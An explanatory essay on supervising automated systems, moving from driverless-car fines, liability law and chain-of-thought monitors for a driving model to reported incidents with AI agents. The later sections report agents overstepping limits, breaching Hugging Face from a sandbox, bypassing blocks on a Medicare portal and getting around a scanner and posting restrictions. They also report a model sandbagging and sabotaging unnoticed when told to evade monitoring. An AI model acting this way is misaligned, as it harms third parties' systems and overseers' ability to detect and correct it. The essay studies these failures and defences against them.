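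Finland avoids part of this problem by basing fines for serious speeding on income. Suppose the two drivers earn €300 and €120 a day, so each budget is half a day's income. A fine of 40% of daily income (€120 and €48) would deter neither driver, and a fine of 60% (€180 and €72) would deter both. The supervisor could no longer use the difference in their incomes to get half of the drivers to slow down. But it would have to know what everyone earned, which creates another privacy problem.

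The supervisor needs sensitive information if it infers drivers' budgets from their behaviour. A record of how much each person would pay to arrive sooner would be at least as valuable to an insurer or a retailer as the data that GM sold. The supervisor only needs the overall distribution of budgets, which it could estimate without keeping individual profiles.

A company may pay the fines for driverless cars. A company with a large fleet can treat them as a running cost and offer faster trips to passengers who pay extra, while the same fines might bankrupt a small competitor. Penalties that rise with repeated violations would help, as would limits on the service, such as suspending a permit, which a company can't avoid by paying.

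Fairness also depends on what the supervisor measures. If a revision makes brave drivers on the simulated ring road ten seconds faster per lap and an equal number of cautious drivers five seconds slower, the average lap time improves and the supervisor counts the revision as a success. The supervisor would have to report results separately for each group to show which drivers were worse off.

Drivers also need to know which rule applies today. Dell'Anna proposes that revisions follow a stated policy so that people can understand them. Dell'Anna also proposes that the supervisor take into account how similar a new rule is to the old one, because large changes may make the system less stable. A city could add a notice period and a way to appeal, although both would make the supervisor slower to correct a bad rule.

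### Can a learning machine leave nobody responsible?

If an automatic supervisor lowers a fine and more people die, it may be unclear who is to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the general problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour. The makers of a machine that keeps learning may lack that control. In his view, society must either give up such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility can't cover everything they do.

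Critics reply that people can still have some control over a system that behaves unpredictably. Sven Nyholm, in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), treats a self-driving car as collaborating with people who set the goals, supervise it and can change how it works. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that ordinary practices of responsibility are more flexible than Matthias assumed. People can ask for an explanation or require someone to put things right, even if nobody predicted the harm.

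Data-driven supervision supports the critics of Matthias's responsibility gap, because the gap gets smaller as records accumulate. When a Waymo car first passed a stopped school bus because of the 2025 fault, the company could plausibly say that nobody had foreseen it. Once the company had found the cause and knew of several violations, it could predict more of them and decide whether to keep its cars on the road.

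That still doesn't cover the first victim, who may be injured before anyone has had a chance to learn of the danger. It could also reward companies for not looking, since a company that keeps few records can keep claiming it didn't know. The law can address this by requiring companies to monitor their systems and holding them responsible for what they should have found out as well as what they knew.

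### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, argues that blame for an accident can fall on a human operator who had limited control over an automated system. She calls this operator a "moral crumple zone" because the blame they take protects the reputation of the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

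The Tempe crash followed much the same pattern. Prosecutors said in 2019 they had found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, but Uber's design and staffing had left her as the only safeguard at the last moment.

The records from such a crash can shift blame onto the person they show. The Uber car's camera recorded the operator, but there was no similar recording of the managers who decided that one operator was enough. Investigators can correct for this by requesting design documents and staffing decisions as well as the car's data, as the NTSB did. The same problem arises with the remote agent who gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus. The video may show why the answer was wrong, but not how long Waymo expected agents to take or why the car accepted an answer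 that its own camera data could have disproved.

### Naming a company in advance

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to settle who is responsible before an accident happens. Every car that the government authorises as self-driving must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers for how the car drives. The company must be of good repute and have the money and competence to meet its obligations. If the car makes journeys without anyone in charge, a licensed operator is responsible for overseeing them. The regulator can fine these companies, order them to make changes, or suspend or withdraw their permission.

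A person who sits in a self-driving car and is able to take over is called the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, this person generally can't be prosecuted for the way it drives, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the car's insurer pays an injured pedestrian first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the pedestrian doesn't have to work out which engineer made a mistake.

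The Act also covers conduct like Cruise's. A company commits an offence if it gives the regulator false or misleading safety information or withholds information it must provide, and the offence is more serious if it leads to a death or serious injury. The company must nominate an individual who can also be prosecuted. Separate government inspectors investigate incidents to find their causes, not to assign blame, which may make witnesses more willing to talk.

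This makes sure that someone has to explain the harm, pay for it and correct the fault. It doesn't answer Matthias's moral question, because a company can accept legal responsibility for something that nobody inside it could have foreseen. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot services from spring 2026.

The risk that Elish describes is greatest when the car prompts its user to take over. The user gets a transition period, and when it ends, loses the legal protection and may have to answer for a crash. The Act requires the car to keep driving safely during that period and to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. Drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator took up to 26 seconds to resume control, so regulators will have to decide how long the period should be for someone who is slow, tired or reading.

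## Does supervision work on systems that plan in words and act through software?

A driverless taxi has one job, and engineers can express many of its limits as numbers. Limits are harder to define for systems built on language models, which are programs trained on text to produce text. An office agent might book travel in the morning and write software in the afternoon. Its permitted scope is often just a few sentences of instructions, which a monitor has to interpret before it can check whether the agent is following them. An alarm for unfamiliar tasks would probably go off constantly, because people use these agents for many kinds of new work.

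But these systems also give the supervisor a new kind of data. Many write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A supervisor can compare this text with what the system does next.

### Checking a car's motion against its words

Some driving models now produce this kind of text too. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) studies Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA. The model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, and outputs a short explanation of what the car should do, along with a path for the next 6.4 seconds. For example, it might explain that the car should change lanes because the traffic ahead is slow and there is a gap to the left.

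The researchers ran the model in a simulator that reconstructs real drives, and collected 150 pairs of explanations and paths. They first judged each explanation without looking at the path, and counted it as reliable if it described the scene accurately, proposed something safe and made sense. Only 100 passed. Of the 50 that failed, 43 got the scene wrong, for instance by describing a car in the next lane as being ahead. Of the 75 explanations about keeping in lane, 61 were reliable, compared with only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes.

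They then checked whether the path carried out the stated manoeuvre. It did for 74 of the 100 reliable explanations.

Yu and colleagues built three monitors to find these mismatches. The simplest translates both the explanation and the path into manoeuvres from a fixed list and checks that they match. Another gives the explanation and the car's planned positions to a "judge", usually a language model, which scores their agreement from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. The most advanced also uses a detailed map to give the judge the car's planned position relative to its lane.

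The lane matters because roads bend. In one case the explanation was to nudge left around a trash bin. The road curved right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. Relative to the centre of the lane, however, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, which matches the explanation.

| Monitor | Judge | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Median time per check |
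|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | None | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Positions only | Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | Not measured |
| Positions and lane | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | Not measured |
| Positions and lane | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Positions and lane | Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Positions and lane | Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

Adding the lane reduced false alarms for all four judges. Some of the remaining errors came from reading the words too literally. Qwen, for example, rejected a "stop" because the car was still moving at a few centimetres a second. The judges also had no data on other vehicles, so they had to guess whether a car was keeping its distance from the one in front.

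Speed is another problem, because the driving model makes a new plan ten times a second. DeepSeek could check only about one plan in 38. Jev, which outputs probabilities instead of text, almost kept up but raised the most false alarms. A monitor may not need to check every plan, since successive plans overlap. It could also require two alarms in a row. With Qwen as the judge, this raised the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88% but cut the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

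### When the words and the motion agree

A mismatch between a path and its explanation is a useful warning sign. Of the 100 paths with reliable explanations, nine were unsafe, and seven of these didn't match their explanations. The lane-aware monitor flagged all seven with every judge, but it also flagged 18 to 38 of the 91 safe paths. A detector of unfamiliar camera images caught three of the nine unsafe paths at best, and a simple rule about following distance caught four. Yu and colleagues describe these two methods as basic reference points, so better safety monitors might do as well as theirs.

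Agreement between the explanation and the path is much weaker evidence of safety. The other two unsafe paths did exactly what their explanations said, as did five of the 15 unsafe paths in a separate set from hazardous scenes. One of the unreliable explanations proposed nudging left to overtake while another car was approaching in the opposite lane. If the path had followed that explanation, a perfect consistency monitor would have accepted it. Such a monitor would also have helped little with the Austin school bus in January, when the car drove on after a remote agent told it that the bus's signals weren't active.

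The monitor's results also depend on people having removed the 50 unreliable explanations by hand. Those 50 pairs included 8 of the collection's 17 unsafe paths. Nobody would remove them on a real road, so a working system would need another monitor to check the explanation against the scene. The team tested the monitor only on recorded pairs, so the results don't show whether acting on its alarms would make driving safer.

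The words may also have little to do with how the model reached its decision. Yu and colleagues cite a benchmark, VLADriveBench, in which Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning influenced its actions but the reasoning of another driving model, ORION, did not. This matters less for catching mismatches, because if a car's explanation is that it will stop and its path runs through the junction, something is wrong whether or not the explanation influenced the path. It matters more if a supervisor uses the words to work out what a system is trying to do, as supervisors of software agents often want to.

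### Single actions, whole runs and written reasoning

A software agent acts by running commands, editing files and sending requests to other computers. Many safeguards check these actions one at a time, blocking forbidden ones and requiring the user's approval for sensitive ones.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why this wasn't enough for an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and got around the restrictions meant to keep it from posting there. Both instructions were in plain English, and a monitor would have had to determine which one took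 priority.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt, but the model found a way around it. OpenAI argues that each step could look acceptable on its own even though nobody would have approved the result.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that examines the whole run so far. If the run seems to be heading past a limit, the monitor can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to let it continue. OpenAI tested the change by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

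This evidence is encouraging but limited. OpenAI gives no detection rate, and it had designed its new safeguards using earlier failures like these. One of the missed actions was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on a shared computer. It did no damage only because it happened to time out.

An agent's written reasoning may reveal things that a list of its actions can't, such as what it is about to do and whether it has recognised that it lacks permission. When the model got around the scanner, it wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so. A monitor that saw only the commands would have had to infer this.

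### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

This advantage lasts only as long as models keep writing down the relevant parts of their reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, that Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and has more control over what it writes there. Forkast reports that OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

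OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has found no sign of Astra hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the technical document released with the model, in which OpenAI reports that its standard evaluations also showed a decrease.

According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses "looped Transformers", a design that passes information through the same layers of the network repeatedly. This lets a model do more of its computing without writing anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They feared other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

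OpenAI also says that Astra behaves better. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This result is hard to interpret if Astra's reasoning also reveals less. Suppose each model misbehaves in 100 tasks, and the monitor catches 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's. Astra would get half as many flags without behaving any better. Some of the improvement is probably still real, because Astra also did better in separate tests of whether it stayed within its authorised scope.

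### Hugging Face: warnings that didn't stop the test

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. They were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but they went looking for answers outside it. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

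Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort through its security records, and that a combination of signals in those records revealed the attack. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that, by Hugging Face's account, the agents entered its production systems on 11 July and the company cut off their access on 13 July. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, finishing in hours what would usually take days.

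OpenAI took longer to understand what was happening, despite earlier warnings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one of its teams saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an unauthorised message board. According to the company's technical report, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July another alert led them to take a compromised internal service offline. Cybersecurity tests resumed two days later, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet.

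A third alert, on 19 July, led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI made the connection nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems and 23 days after the June alert.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. In June, an alert reached people who could have recommended stopping the run, but they underestimated what it meant, so more data wouldn't have helped much. Outsiders know less about this period than about the attack itself. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research for an independent review, but only of events from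 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Both companies have since changed how they respond. Hugging Face says a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as Sol has access to tools during training or evaluation. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

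### The Medicare portal: records that nobody had reviewed

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending for an internal evaluation on 18 June when it gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal run for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that the portal held aggregate figures and no individual medical histories. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

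Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had rejected the agent's requests before the agent found a way around the blocks. Even so, the government didn't detect the breach, and its investigation will examine why.

OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August, while reviewing old training and evaluation runs because of the Hugging Face incident. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access, by emailing a public inbox. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the wait to "validating and investigating the facts". The company later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

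The government was also slow. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that staff read the email on 11 September, told the national cybersecurity agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11 July | 18 June |
| First to notice | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
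| Records used | Its own security records | Records of past AI training and evaluation runs |
| Time until someone noticed | About 2 days | About 8 weeks |
| Time until both organisations knew | 9 days | 85 days |

The Hugging Face attack involved thousands of actions, so it was easier to notice, just as a large rise in a fleet's crash rate is easier to detect than a small one. But a better detector would have shortened only part of the Medicare delay, because for nearly four weeks OpenAI knew about the access and hadn't told the people who ran the portal.

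Australia has set up a taskforce to review how the government handles AI-related cyber incidents, alongside a forensic investigation. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* says the taskforce's findings will inform planned legislation on AI standards. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, with a slower process for incidents that affect other organisations. The six reports released with it apparently didn't mention Medicare.

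### Better records or firmer limits?

There is a good case for responding to these incidents with fuller logs and faster review. The records that revealed the Medicare access were about two months old when someone first examined them for misbehaviour. OpenAI already had monitors for written reasoning in July, but it wasn't running them on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

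That claim is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the investigation, so detecting this incident doesn't show how well the system would detect a different one. An alert also has to lead to action, and the June alert didn't.

Even under the new procedure, an agent could keep working for an hour after OpenAI finds worrying activity, because OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes and they then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The agents in the Hugging Face attack took about 17,600 recorded actions between 9 and 13 July, or roughly 150 an hour. Some actions also can't be undone. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results that its model had posted to GitHub, but other people had already seen them, and six later record-setting entries cited them. That did little harm, but posting patient records would have been far worse.

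Others think monitoring can only supplement strict access limits and sound training. OpenAI leans this way. In its account of Astra, it calls alignment (training a model to behave as intended) its "primary lever" and monitoring an additional layer of protection.

The causes of the July attack support this position. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. Agents that couldn't succeed legitimately kept trying other things. Some had also received rewards in training after probing parts of their environment they weren't supposed to use. A monitor might catch the resulting behaviour, but training agents to stop when a task is impossible would address the cause. In a test OpenAI designed afterwards, giving a model the instructions and software setup from OpenAI's public products could make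 it over 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure.

But limits and training fail too. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. Engineers also cannot turn every written instruction into a barrier, as the conflict between Slack and GitHub shows. And OpenAI learned from using monitors to review the agents' written reasoning that its training had encouraged the wrong behaviour. Without those records, it would have had much less reason to doubt the training.

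The second position is more convincing about how to prevent harm, but it undervalues monitoring as a way to find out that the other safeguards have failed. How strong the limits need to be depends on how quickly people can respond. A taxi needs enough road to stop after its monitor detects a problem. Similarly, a software agent's limits have to hold until someone has noticed the problem, understood it and shut the agent down. Under OpenAI's new rules, that could take an hour after a monitor flags the problem, but in the summer of 2026 it took weeks. If models' reasoning becomes harder to read, responding may take longer again, and the limits will have to be stronger.
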